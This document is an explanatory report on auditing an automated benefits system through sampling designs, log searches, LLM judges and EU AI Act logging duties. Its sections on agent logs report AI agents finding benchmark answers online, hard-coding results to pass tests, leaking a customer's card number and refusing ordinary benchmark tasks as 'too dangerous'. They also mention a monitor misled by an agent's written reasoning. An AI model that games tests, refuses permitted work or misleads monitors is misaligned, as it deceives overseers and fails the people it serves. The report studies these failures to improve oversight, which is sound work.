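This works only if someone picks the right group. If people paid every four weeks made up a tenth of a larger group, and everyone else in it had the normal error rate, the larger group's error rate would be 7.8%, and ten checks would raise the alarm only about 4% of the time.

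When the aim is to estimate the overall error rate, statisticians divide the checks by Neyman allocation, here in the version that allows for unequal costs:

number of checks in a group is proportional to N × S / √c

N is the number of claims in the group, and c is the cost of one check. S is the standard deviation of a single result, which is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. The office has to estimate p from earlier audits. A large group gets more checks because it contributes more to the total, and a group with a mixture of right and wrong decisions gets more because its error rate is harder to estimate.

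Under the formula, the number of checks a group gets is inversely proportional to the square root of the time each check takes. Suppose two groups have the same size and error rate, but a check takes 20 minutes in the first, where self-employed people have to send accounts, and 5 minutes in the second. The first group then gets half as many checks as the second. Officials with 5,000 minutes should make about 167 slow checks and 333 quick ones.

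The division of checks that best estimates the overall error rate is a poor one for protecting small groups. For the payslip fault, if every check costs the same, Neyman allocation would give only 17 of 1,000 checks to the people paid every four weeks. Their error rate is very high, but there are too few of them to affect the overall rate much. Splitting the checks 500 and 500 widens the margin of error for the overall rate from 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points, but it measures the small group's error rate to within about four points.

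### Giving each claim its own chance

Officials can also give every claim its own chance of selection, for example a higher one if it involves a new form or a large sum. They then correct for the unequal chances by weighting each result by the inverse of its chance:

estimated number of wrong decisions = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the wrong decisions found

In the example above, the weights are 10 for people paid every four weeks and 1,990 for everyone else, which gives 22,900 wrong decisions, or 2.29% again.

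The method is unbiased as long as none of the chances is zero, but it can still be imprecise. If the officials happened to find 11 errors outside the small group instead of 10, their estimate would rise by 1,990.

### The trap of checking only flagged cases

An office with little time may prefer to check only the claims that a risk model flags as suspicious. If the model flags 10,000 claims and officials find that 400 of the 1,000 they check are wrong, they know that about 40% of flagged claims are wrong. They know nothing about the other 990,000, which could contain 16,000 wrong decisions or 50,000. If the model does not flag claims with four-weekly pay, the payslip fault will not affect the officials' figures.

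Retraining can make the gap permanent. A model that learns only from checked claims gets no examples of the failures it missed. If engineers also treat unchecked claims as correct, the model learns that four-weekly pay is a sign of a correct decision. A bank has a similar problem when it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). Its other audits go mainly to returns that look likely to owe more. The IRS uses only the random audits to train the model that scores this risk, so the model's past choices do not limit what it can learn.

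The drawback of random audits is that they use effort on harmless cases. If 2% of decisions are wrong, about 490 of every 500 random checks will find nothing, and each of those may require an honest claimant to find payslips and a tenancy agreement. Critics of the IRS's random audits make the same complaint, and the agency has been under pressure to do fewer.

Henderson and colleagues measured what is lost through random selection by replaying real random audits from 2006 to 2014. For each year, an algorithm chose 600 tax returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. All the methods started with two years of random choices.

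| How the algorithm chose returns | Unreported tax found | Average bias in the estimate for all taxpayers | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
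| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Choosing 10% of the audits at random cut the bias by more than half, and the 5% fall in tax found was within the experiment's uncertainty. But always choosing the returns with the highest predicted amounts found at least as much money, so the results do not show that an auditor needs random checks to catch familiar problems. The researchers think the model's errors and yearly changes in the returns gave it enough variety to learn from, and they warn that this might not hold for a larger population. Adding non-random audits to the training data also improved the model's predictions.

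Random checks are most useful for finding failures that nobody has thought of. In the benefits system, they are the only part of the audit that could find a new fault in a kind of claim that falls outside the listed groups and that no risk model flags.

### Moving checks as results arrive

Adaptive sampling uses earlier results to decide where to check next. The last row of the table shows an example that Henderson and colleagues designed. Their method sorts tax returns into bins by predicted risk, picks a bin at random, favoring those with higher average risk, and then picks a return at random from that bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the auditor can weight the results. The resulting estimate is noisy, though, and its standard deviation of 31% would be too high for many purposes. With a more cautious setting, the standard deviation fell to 24.5% and the method found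 $40.5 million.

A simple adaptive rule can end checks on a group too soon. If officials find no errors in 50 checks of a group, its estimated error rate is zero, S in Neyman's formula is zero, and the group gets no checks the next month. If a fault begins there a year later, the checks will miss it. Every group therefore needs a minimum number of checks, however good its record.

### Looking at the results every day

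Checking results every day can catch faults early, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. If each day's results are tested separately at the 5% level for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Testing the running total instead lowers that chance, because each total includes the data from earlier days, but it is still about 25% after 20 equally spaced checks.

Sequential tests allow constant looking. One version keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after each check:

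- after a wrong decision, multiply the score by p₁ / p₀
- after a correct decision, multiply it by (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is a rate that would be worrying. While the true rate is p₀, the average multiplier is 1, because p₀ × (p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) = 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the official looks at it, so she can raise an alarm as soon as it does.

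Suppose she checks claims from people paid every four weeks, with p₀ at 2% and p₁ at 20%. Each wrong decision multiplies the score by 10, and each correct one multiplies it by about 0.82. If 60% of these decisions are wrong, the score reaches 20 after three or four checks on average. Small changes are still hard to detect, and she would need nearly 15,000 checks on average to notice the overall rate rise from 2.00% to 2.29%.

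The score can sink far below 1 during a long normal period, and it takes time to recover when a fault begins. She can restart the score each month, but the 5% limit then applies to each month separately.

Related methods produce a confidence sequence, a range of plausible error rates that the auditor recalculates after every check. With a 95% sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every range contains the true rate, so she can stop whenever the range is narrow enough. *RiLACS* (2021) applies this to election audits, in which officials compare a reported result with a sample of paper ballots. Some of these audits could stop significantly earlier than audits using existing methods because they used the reported vote totals.

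### How content platforms sample

Social media companies have run audits of this kind for years. They estimate prevalence, the share of all views that went to content that broke their rules. Meta counts views instead of posts because a post that breaks the rules may reach a million people or nobody. The measure assumes that harm is proportional to views.

Meta says people review a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram and label each as violating its policies or not. For some kinds of violation, it samples more heavily where they are more likely. Two people may review the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. When a violation is too rare to estimate precisely, Meta publishes only an upper limit, as an auditor would after finding few errors in a sample. The figures exclude private messages.

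Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) summarises an outside review in which a group of experts judged the method sound. They also recommended adding measures like those in crime statistics, such as the number of victims, which an average over views cannot show.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%. Meta attributes the fall to its use of language models to enforce the rules and the rise to world events.

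A prevalence figure can also change because the checking changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, reported that the prevalence of nudity on Instagram had apparently risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and attributed this to better training and procedures for reviewers, which had changed how they labelled the samples. It also announced that Meta's next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence, so the later fall on Facebook may be partly due to a new way of measuring. Meta now publishes every six months instead of every quarter, which *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) links to the timing of reports required by EU law.

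YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. According to Barnett (2021) in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, the company sorts views into four risk levels, plus a group for videos without a score. It samples about 4,000 views a day and sends the videos to trained reviewers. Each day it redivides the sample among the groups, using their violation rates over the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested testing a shorter period because a 90-day average may be a poor guide when rates change quickly.

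He illustrated the division with a made-up set of views in which 0.2% break the rules. The sample sizes match Neyman allocation with equal costs.

| Group | Share of views | Violation rate | Views checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

The estimate from these 4,000 views has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to be as precise. Doubling the number of scored groups to eight reduced the standard deviation only to 0.052 points.

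YouTube's published rate for views of rule-breaking videos was 0.18% in the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of 0.01 points. In late 2017 it was between 0.63% and 0.72%, according to the NZ Herald, although the company would not disclose the total number of these views. Google paid for Barnett's assessment. He did not have YouTube's data or code and did not evaluate its reviewers, so his approval covers the statistical design but not the labels. The rate also changes with the rules, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on gambling content in early 2025 raised it slightly.

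Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection depends on this weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant keeps items with very low scores from having no chance of being sampled. A language model labels the sampled items, which costs about 95% less than human review, and the program weights each result by the inverse of the item's chance of being sampled. In three policy areas, the share of sampled items that broke the rules was 6 to 11 times as high as when Pinterest weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each area, the company can typically detect a week-to-week change equal to 5% to 6.5% of the usual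 rate. It keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

Concentrating checks too heavily on risky items can make an estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, adding the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because violations with low scores rarely enter such a sample and each one that does carries a very large weight. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the margin widened but the estimate stayed nearly unbiased, so even a poor risk model can be used to choose what to check.

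Mistakes in the labels are harder to correct. If 0.1% of items break the rules and the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the flagged items will be harmless, and checking more items will not lower that share. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, and *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes an expert-labelled reference set for testing both people and models.

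Pinterest can estimate prevalence in experiments without new labels. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes how the company uses one labelled sample to find the violation rate at each level of the risk score, then applies those rates to the logs of each experiment. In Pinterest's tests, the results closely matched the usual estimates. The benefits office could use this method to compare experiment groups without labelling new cases each time, but the method could not reveal a new fault that left the risk score unchanged.

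### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors use discovery sampling to look for rare but serious problems. The auditor chooses a rate that would be unacceptable and the chance she wants of finding at least one case at that rate, and these determine the sample size. For a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 0.5% of payments, she needs 598 checks. If she finds a single case, she stops estimating and investigates. The method works better for a forged invoice, which is alarming on its own, than for a misread rent, which looks like any other mistake.

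Auditors also often give each pound, rather than each payment, the same chance of selection, so a payment of £5,000 is ten times as likely to enter the sample as one of £500. The benefits office could use this method to find large overpayments. But a refused claim would have no chance of selection because no money is paid, so the office would have to weight refusals by the amount claimed.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines weighted sampling with confidence sequences. An auditor using this method checks transactions until she can estimate the misstated share of the money to a chosen accuracy. If an AI model predicts accurately enough which transactions are wrong, its predictions can guide the sampling.

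### A plan for 1,000 checks a month

The benefits office might divide its 83 hours like this:

| Checks | Which claims | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Random choice from all claims | Estimate the overall error rate and find unexpected faults |
| 300 | Ten from each of 30 groups | Catch faults concentrated in a small group |
| 100 | Held back until results arrive | Follow up groups with three or more errors |
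| 50 | Claims that the risk model scores highest | Find errors of a familiar kind |
| 50 | Claims that another official has already checked | Measure the officials' own mistakes |

The 500 random checks estimate the overall error rate to within 1.2 percentage points each month and within 0.35 points over a year. Half the 30 groups should cover recent changes, such as a new form or a new version of the payslip reader. The other half can rotate through pay periods, regions and types of benefit. At the normal 2% error rate, 30 groups of ten checks would produce a false alarm about once in three years. A group that normally has more errors needs a higher alarm threshold.

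If people paid every four weeks are one of the groups, the office has a 99% chance of catching the payslip fault in the first month. It would then use 50 of the reserved checks to confirm the fault and search the log for everyone affected. If nobody chose that group, the random checks would still have a 77% chance of including at least one of the extra errors, but an official would have to notice what was unusual about that error.

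The renters are harder to find. Suppose 20,000 people a month use version 7 of the form and the system wrongly refuses 1,000 of them because of their rent. The error rate among all version 7 users is about 7%, and ten checks would raise the alarm only 3% of the time. If the office instead checked ten refused claims from renters who had used version 7, and half of those refusals were wrong, the checks would raise the alarm about 95% of the time. The office should therefore sample refusals separately from payments whenever a form has just changed.

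## How can a failure be found in logs that no one has time to read?

The office's plan for 1,000 checks works best for groups that somebody thought to list. A computer can look for other groups by searching all one million records. Software can compare combinations of fields, such as form version and region, and a language model can do the first reading of conversations or transcripts.

### Comparing combinations of fields

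*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes Slice Finder, a program that looks for subgroups ("slices") in which a model performs badly. It can do this with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the records to separate good results from bad ones, or with a lattice search, which starts with single fields and then combines them. On the benefits log, a lattice search would work like this:

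1. An analyst chooses the outcome to compare. Officials know whether a decision was wrong for only 1,000 claims a month, so she uses refusals, which the log shows for every claim.
2. The program forms a subgroup for each value of each field, such as "renter" or "form version 7", and compares its refusal rate with everyone else's.
3. It reports a subgroup if the gap is large enough to matter (here, ten percentage points) and unlikely to be due to chance.
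4. It combines the remaining subgroups in pairs, then in threes, and tests them too. It does not subdivide a subgroup that it has already reported.

Suppose the system normally refuses 12% of claims. Of the month's claimants, 400,000 rent their homes, 20,000 use version 7 of the form, and 8,000 do both.

| Subgroup | Claims | Share refused | Share refused among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 400,000 | 12.25% | 12.0% |
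| Version 7 | 20,000 | 17.0% | 12.0% |
| Renters who used version 7 | 8,000 | 24.5% | 12.0% |

The two fields pass the ten-point test only in combination. If the analyst had set the minimum at four points, the program would have reported version 7 and stopped, and an engineer would still have had to work out which of that version's users were affected.

The gap for renters as a whole is only a quarter of a point, but it is almost four standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With a million records, even tiny differences pass a test of statistical significance, so the minimum gap does most of the filtering.

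The number of subgroups to search grows quickly as fields are combined. A log with 30 fields and five possible values for each has 150 single-value subgroups, 10,875 pairs and 507,500 combinations of three. *AutoSlicer* (2022) shortens the search by setting a minimum size, because if a subgroup is too small, every subgroup within it is too. One version also starts its combinations from the subgroups with the lowest p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the subgroup were no different.

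A high refusal rate does not prove the refusals are wrong, since some groups may qualify less often. The search gives officials a list of places to look, and checking a few refused claims from renters who had used version 7 would then reveal the misread rents.

The analyst could search for wrong decisions directly among the claims that officials have checked. But a month's 1,000 checks include only about eight renters who used version 7, one of whom had their rent misread.

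### Five hundred false alarms

Chance is a bigger problem when each subgroup has few cases. An analyst who tests 10,000 subgroups at the 5% level can also expect about 500 false alarms, even if the system treats every subgroup equally well. If 20 subgroups really are failing and her test detects 16 of them, her list will have about 515 entries, and 97% of them will be false alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a p-value must be below 0.000005 to raise an alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it makes real failures harder to detect. In a subgroup with 100 checked claims, where two errors would be normal, six errors would raise an alarm in a single test, but 12 are needed after the correction.

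The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their share of the list. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit:

limit for the k-th smallest p-value = k × q / number of tests

Here q is the share of false alarms she will accept. If q is 10% and there are 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.00001 for the smallest p-value and 0.0002 for the twentieth smallest. She finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then reports its subgroup and every subgroup with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than 10% of the reported subgroups will be false alarms. This guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, but tests on overlapping subgroups may be neither.

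Slice Finder also controls false discoveries. A search that tests subgroups one after another has no full list of p-values to sort, but it can use alpha-investing. The search starts with an allowance of error probability, uses some on each test and gets some back with each discovery.

Whatever correction she uses, the analyst should confirm the results on new cases. If she retests her 515 subgroups on the next month's checks at the 5% level, about 25 of the false alarms and 13 of the 16 real failures will remain. Correcting the retest for 515 tests instead of 10,000 would remove nearly all the remaining false alarms. New cases also give a fairer estimate of how bad each failure is, because the worst results in the first search are partly due to chance.

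If the analyst waits a month, a temporary fault may be gone by then. The analyst can instead split one month's checked claims at random, search one half, and confirm any findings on the other. But each half has only 500 claims, which makes small failing groups even harder to find.

### Groups that no field describes

These searches cannot find a group if the log has no field that marks it. Domino, a 2022 method, was designed for images and other data without such fields. It uses a model to turn each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. It then groups cases with similar embeddings and similar errors, and looks for a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's.

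Among photographs of payslips, such a method might find a cluster of failures that share one employer's layout, even though nobody had recorded the layout. As with the hidden groups in the chest X-rays, this would work only if the embedding reflected the layout. An analyst must also apply the same corrections and confirm each cluster on new cases, because a program that draws its own groups can always find some that look bad.

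### Sorting conversations by topic

A chatbot's log has few useful fields, so a language model can create some. Anthropic built *Clio* (2024) to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in four stages, which *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, describes as follows:

1. One model extracts facts about each conversation, called facets, such as its topic. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
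2. A second model turns one facet into embeddings, and a program groups similar conversations.
3. A third model writes a summary of each group.
4. A fourth model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains details such as names.

The grouping method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of central points. It assigns each conversation to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its conversations, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. *Clio* then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and move down to "assistance writing a dark comedy". She can also colour the groups by another facet, such as language or the number of messages.

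The map can reveal topics that nobody expected, but it does not show whether the answers were right. If the benefits chatbot gave everyone the wrong deadline for appeals, the map would show a normal group called "questions about appeals". An unusually large number of messages per conversation might be a clue, as might a sudden increase in the group's size after a software update.

Small failures can also go unseen because *Clio* protects privacy by removing groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50, or few users. A fault that affected 30 people would then not appear, even if they all described it in the same words. A larger fault can also be missed if the people affected ask about many different things, because *Clio* sorts their conversations by topic.

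### Reading every transcript with one question

When an analyst knows what she is looking for, she can have an LLM judge put the same question to every transcript. Dubois and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, set out seven steps for doing this and illustrate them with an example of their own:

1. *Define the purpose.* They had run AI agents on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and wanted to know whether the results were valid.
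2. *Prepare the logs.* They removed incomplete runs, put the remaining records in a common format and built a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. *Explore.* They read some low-scoring runs and found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals in other words.
4. *Refine the question.* "Did the test work?" became a question about how often agents had refused.
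5. *Build a scanner.* This is their word for any automatic check of logs. Their LLM judge sorted each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial, indirect or critical. At first it sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading it, so they clarified its instructions.
6. *Validate.* They compared the judge's answers with a researcher's labels.
7. *Use the results.* They counted refusals by model and suggest rerunning the affected tasks.

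The judge assigned the right category to 99.0% of the validation transcripts. Its F1 score for detecting whether there was a refusal at all was 0.998 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged).

This result is unusually good, but the question was also very clear. One researcher supplied the labels, and the account names GPT-5 as the judge but credits the score to Sonnet 4. The team also used its validation results to improve the definition of an indirect refusal, then tested the new version on the same validation set. A score on transcripts that weren't used to improve the definition would be more convincing.

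Several of their recommendations would also help the benefits office. The judge should quote the passage that supports its answer, because language models sometimes report things that the transcript does not contain. The judge should also explain its answer before giving a grade and read long transcripts in parts. People should check some transcripts that the judge did not flag. If the office switches to a new model, it should validate the judge again.

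The log should also cover the grader's work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends recording the grader's input, marking scheme and decision. Without this record, an investigator who doubts a grade cannot tell whether the agent or the grader was at fault.

### What agents' scores had hidden

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) show how much searching logs with language models can add. They ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, and searched some of the transcripts with Docent, a program that uses language models to look for behaviour matching a written description. The main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks.

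In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass its tests. These shortcuts can earn the same score as honest work. Failures with the same score also differed greatly in how much harm they would do in real use. An agent that publishes a customer's credit card number gets the same zero as one that gives up. In the flight-booking tests, some agents paid with the wrong card.

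The transcripts also showed faults outside the models. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a missing file or a crashing browser. One benchmark included an instruction not to guess, and some models then withheld correct answers because they were not certain.

The most serious fault was in a customer service test called TAU-bench. Its official agent came with worked examples for the model to imitate, and some of those examples were questions from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and had to discard the results. They would not have found the problem from the scores alone, because an agent that has seen the answers looks capable.

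The researchers checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which measures how often a flag was right but not how much behaviour Docent missed. The eight cases are therefore a minimum. An obstacle in a failed run also may not have caused the failure. To find out, the researchers would have had to remove the obstacle and rerun the task from that point, which they did not have the resources to do.

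### Finding the step that went wrong

An investigator usually wants to know where a run went wrong as well as whether it failed. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could locate and classify the errors in agent traces. Four annotators with experience in software engineering marked 841 errors in 148 traces, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the place and the kind of error only 18.3% of the time in research tasks and 5.0% in software tasks. Models did worse on longer traces, and some traces were too long for any of the models to read at once.

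In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), the newer model GPT-5.4 still scored only 14.6% and 1.4% when given whole traces from *TRAIL*. Its scores rose to 61.6% and 63.8% when it assessed each step separately and also assessed the run as a whole.

The researchers work for Deepchecks and were testing their own framework. Their measure is the share of reported errors that are correct, which favours cautious judges because the errors a judge misses don't lower its score. The improvement was smaller on a measure that counts missed kinds of error but ignores location, from 0.43 to 0.55 for research tasks and from 0.50 to 0.70 for software. Even so, splitting up long traces clearly helped. Finding problems that no single step reveals, such as an agent repeating a failed search, still requires assessing the whole run.

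In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to find only the first mistake in a run. The table compares the models' best results with those from a test on short maths solutions in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026).

| Task | Average steps in a run | Runs with a mistake | Exact step found |
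|---|---|---|---|
| Short maths solutions | Not given | 100 | 85% |
| Biological data analysis | 10 | 38 | 63% |
| Computer use | 33 | 541 | 32% |
| Software engineering | 28 | 306 | 27% |

Length is probably one reason for the difference, but not the only one, since judges did better on computer-use runs than on software runs, which were slightly shorter. The preprint has only a placeholder for its comparison of short and long runs of the same kind. The runs in *CatchBench* (2026) averaged only about nine steps, yet eight of the 11 judges found the decisive mistake in 33% to 45% of them.

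Such scores also need to be compared with a baseline. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first step, so a program that always chose that step would score higher than most of the judges above.

A judge that gets close to the exact step can still save an investigator a lot of reading. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in only 22% of the software runs but came within three steps in 49%. Many failures have no exact step to find, however, because they build up gradually, as happened in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

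The six judges were better at telling whether a run had failed, but they made opposite mistakes. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed runs and wrongly flagged about 55% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged about 17% of correct runs but caught 32% of the failures. Around half of the runs in this test had failed. If only 2% had failed, as in the benefits system, about 97% of GPT-5.5's warnings would have been false.

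### A hundred failures in a million records

Even a much better judge has this problem when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000,000 records contain a certain failure, and a judge catches 90% of those failures but wrongly flags 1% of the other records.

| | Records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the failure | 100 | 90 |
| Without it | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

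Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Officials who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours to check them all. For half the flags to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 11,000.

A judge that catches most faulty runs is of little use if it also flags most clean ones. *trajectory-judge* (2026) includes a judge that detected 99% of faulty agent runs but also flagged every clean run. If 5% of runs were faulty, about 5% of its flags would be correct, no better than flagging runs at random.

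The list of 10,089 records is still useful for finding an example of the failure. One in 112 records on the list has it, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole log. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, officials would need to check about 330 randomly chosen records from the list, or nearly 30,000 from the whole log.

Officials could also have a second judge read the flagged records. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would leave 81 real failures and about 100 false alarms, which officials could check in 15 hours. But if it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain. The office can measure this overlap on a sample before relying on the second judge.

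### Correcting the count

The office may want to know how many failures there are without finding each one. The 10,089 flags are about 100 times too many. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests, removes the expected false alarms:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0001, or 100 failures in a million records, which is the correct number.

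The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the flags are false. If the judge flags the same 10,089 records but its real false-alarm rate is 0.95% instead of 1%, the formula gives (0.010089 − 0.0095) / (0.90 − 0.0095), or 0.00066. The estimate rises from 100 failures to about 660. If the false-alarm rate is 1.01%, the estimate is below zero.

Officials are unlikely to know the false-alarm rate this precisely. If they tested the judge on 1,000 harmless records and it flagged ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%, and the number of failures could be anywhere from none to about 7,000. To measure the rate to within 0.05 percentage points, they would have to test the judge on about 152,000 harmless records. The rate may also change when the office updates its form or receives a different mix of claims.

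The formula works much better for common failures. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the same judge flags 2.78% of all decisions. Using a false-alarm rate of 0.95% instead of 1% changes the estimate only from 2.00% to 2.06%.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's count without separate estimates of its catch rate and false-alarm rate. The judge labels every record, and people label a random sample of the same records. The difference between the two sets of labels in the sample shows how far the judge's total is likely to be wrong:

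estimated rate = judge's rate for all records + (human rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 2.78% of all claims as wrongly decided. Officials check a random 1,000 of those claims, including ones the judge didn't flag, and find 20 wrong decisions where the judge had flagged 28. The estimated error rate for all claims is 2.78% + (2.0% − 2.8%), or 1.98%.

The officials' checks alone would give an estimate of 2.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Adding the judge narrows the margin to about 0.7 points, the same as if the officials had checked nearly 1,700 claims on their own. The margin narrows because the judge agrees with the officials on most claims, so the difference between them varies less than the officials' results do.

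The judge does not have to be accurate for the estimate to be valid, but other conditions matter:

- The people's sample must be random, or the office must know each record's chance of selection and weight the results.
- Their labels must be correct.
- The same judge, with the same instructions, must label the sample and the rest of the records, and nobody may have used the sample to improve it.
- The usual margin of error assumes that the records are independent, so an auditor who samples whole chatbot sessions needs a wider one.

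A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. For the failure that affects 100 records in a million, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of the judge's false alarms and probably no real failure. Chance variation in the false alarms alone would produce a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, some 60 times the failure rate. A later version of the method uses the data to decide how much weight to give the judge, so an unhelpful judge has little influence.

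For such a rare failure, officials do better to sample flagged and unflagged records separately. If they check 500 of the 10,089 flagged records, they will find four or five failures on average, which suggests about 90 on the whole list, give or take 80. If they also check 500 unflagged records and find no failures, then by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the other 990,000, or about 5,900 records, could still have the failure. The judge's flags therefore narrow the search, but these checks don't show that the failure is rare.

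### Judges that make the same mistakes as the system

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the payslip reader is a language model that misreads "four-weekly" as "fortnightly". A closely related model judging from the same photograph may misread it in the same way and approve the result. Dubois and colleagues warn that some judges favour their own answers and those of similar models, and recommend measuring this bias in each dataset. A judge from another company may help, but models from different companies also share many errors.

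The judge's average accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose it catches 90% of the benefits system's 20,000 ordinary errors but only 20% of the 2,900 that result from misread payslips. It still catches 81% of all errors. If officials search its misses for common features, as Slice Finder searches a model's errors, they may find that it rarely catches mistakes about four-weekly pay.

Giving the judge different information helps more than having it reread the same record. The judge could compare the recorded earnings with the employer's tax returns, which the payslip reader did not receive. The office could also remove the agent's explanation from the transcript before the judge reads it, because the model's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor about the Mythos 5 attack.

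Planted errors can test both the judge and human reviewers, but they measure the judge's catch rate only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. So officials must still check a random sample of the records the judge has approved.

To correct the judge, those officials also need evidence from outside the log, so they must check at least some cases against the payslip. If they read only the agent's transcript, they will see "fortnightly" at every step and agree with the judge. Their labels would then contain the same mistake, and prediction-powered inference would give a narrow margin of error around the wrong answer.

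## What do laws and standards require, and would it reveal a systemic failure?

So far, the benefits office has decided for itself what to log and which claims to check, but laws increasingly determine some of these choices. The payslip fault, which wrongly refuses about 2,900 of the 5,000 people a month who are paid every four weeks, is a useful test of what these laws achieve.

### The EU AI Act

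The European Union's AI Act places most of its record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so the invented system would qualify if the office were in the EU. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. An office that built its own system would have both sets of duties.

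The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. Michigan's fraud system, which followed rules that officials had written, would probably fall outside it.

Four duties form a chain:

1. *Logging.* Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation.
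2. *Retention.* Articles 19 and 26 tell the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.
3. *Monitoring.* Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance, following a written plan.
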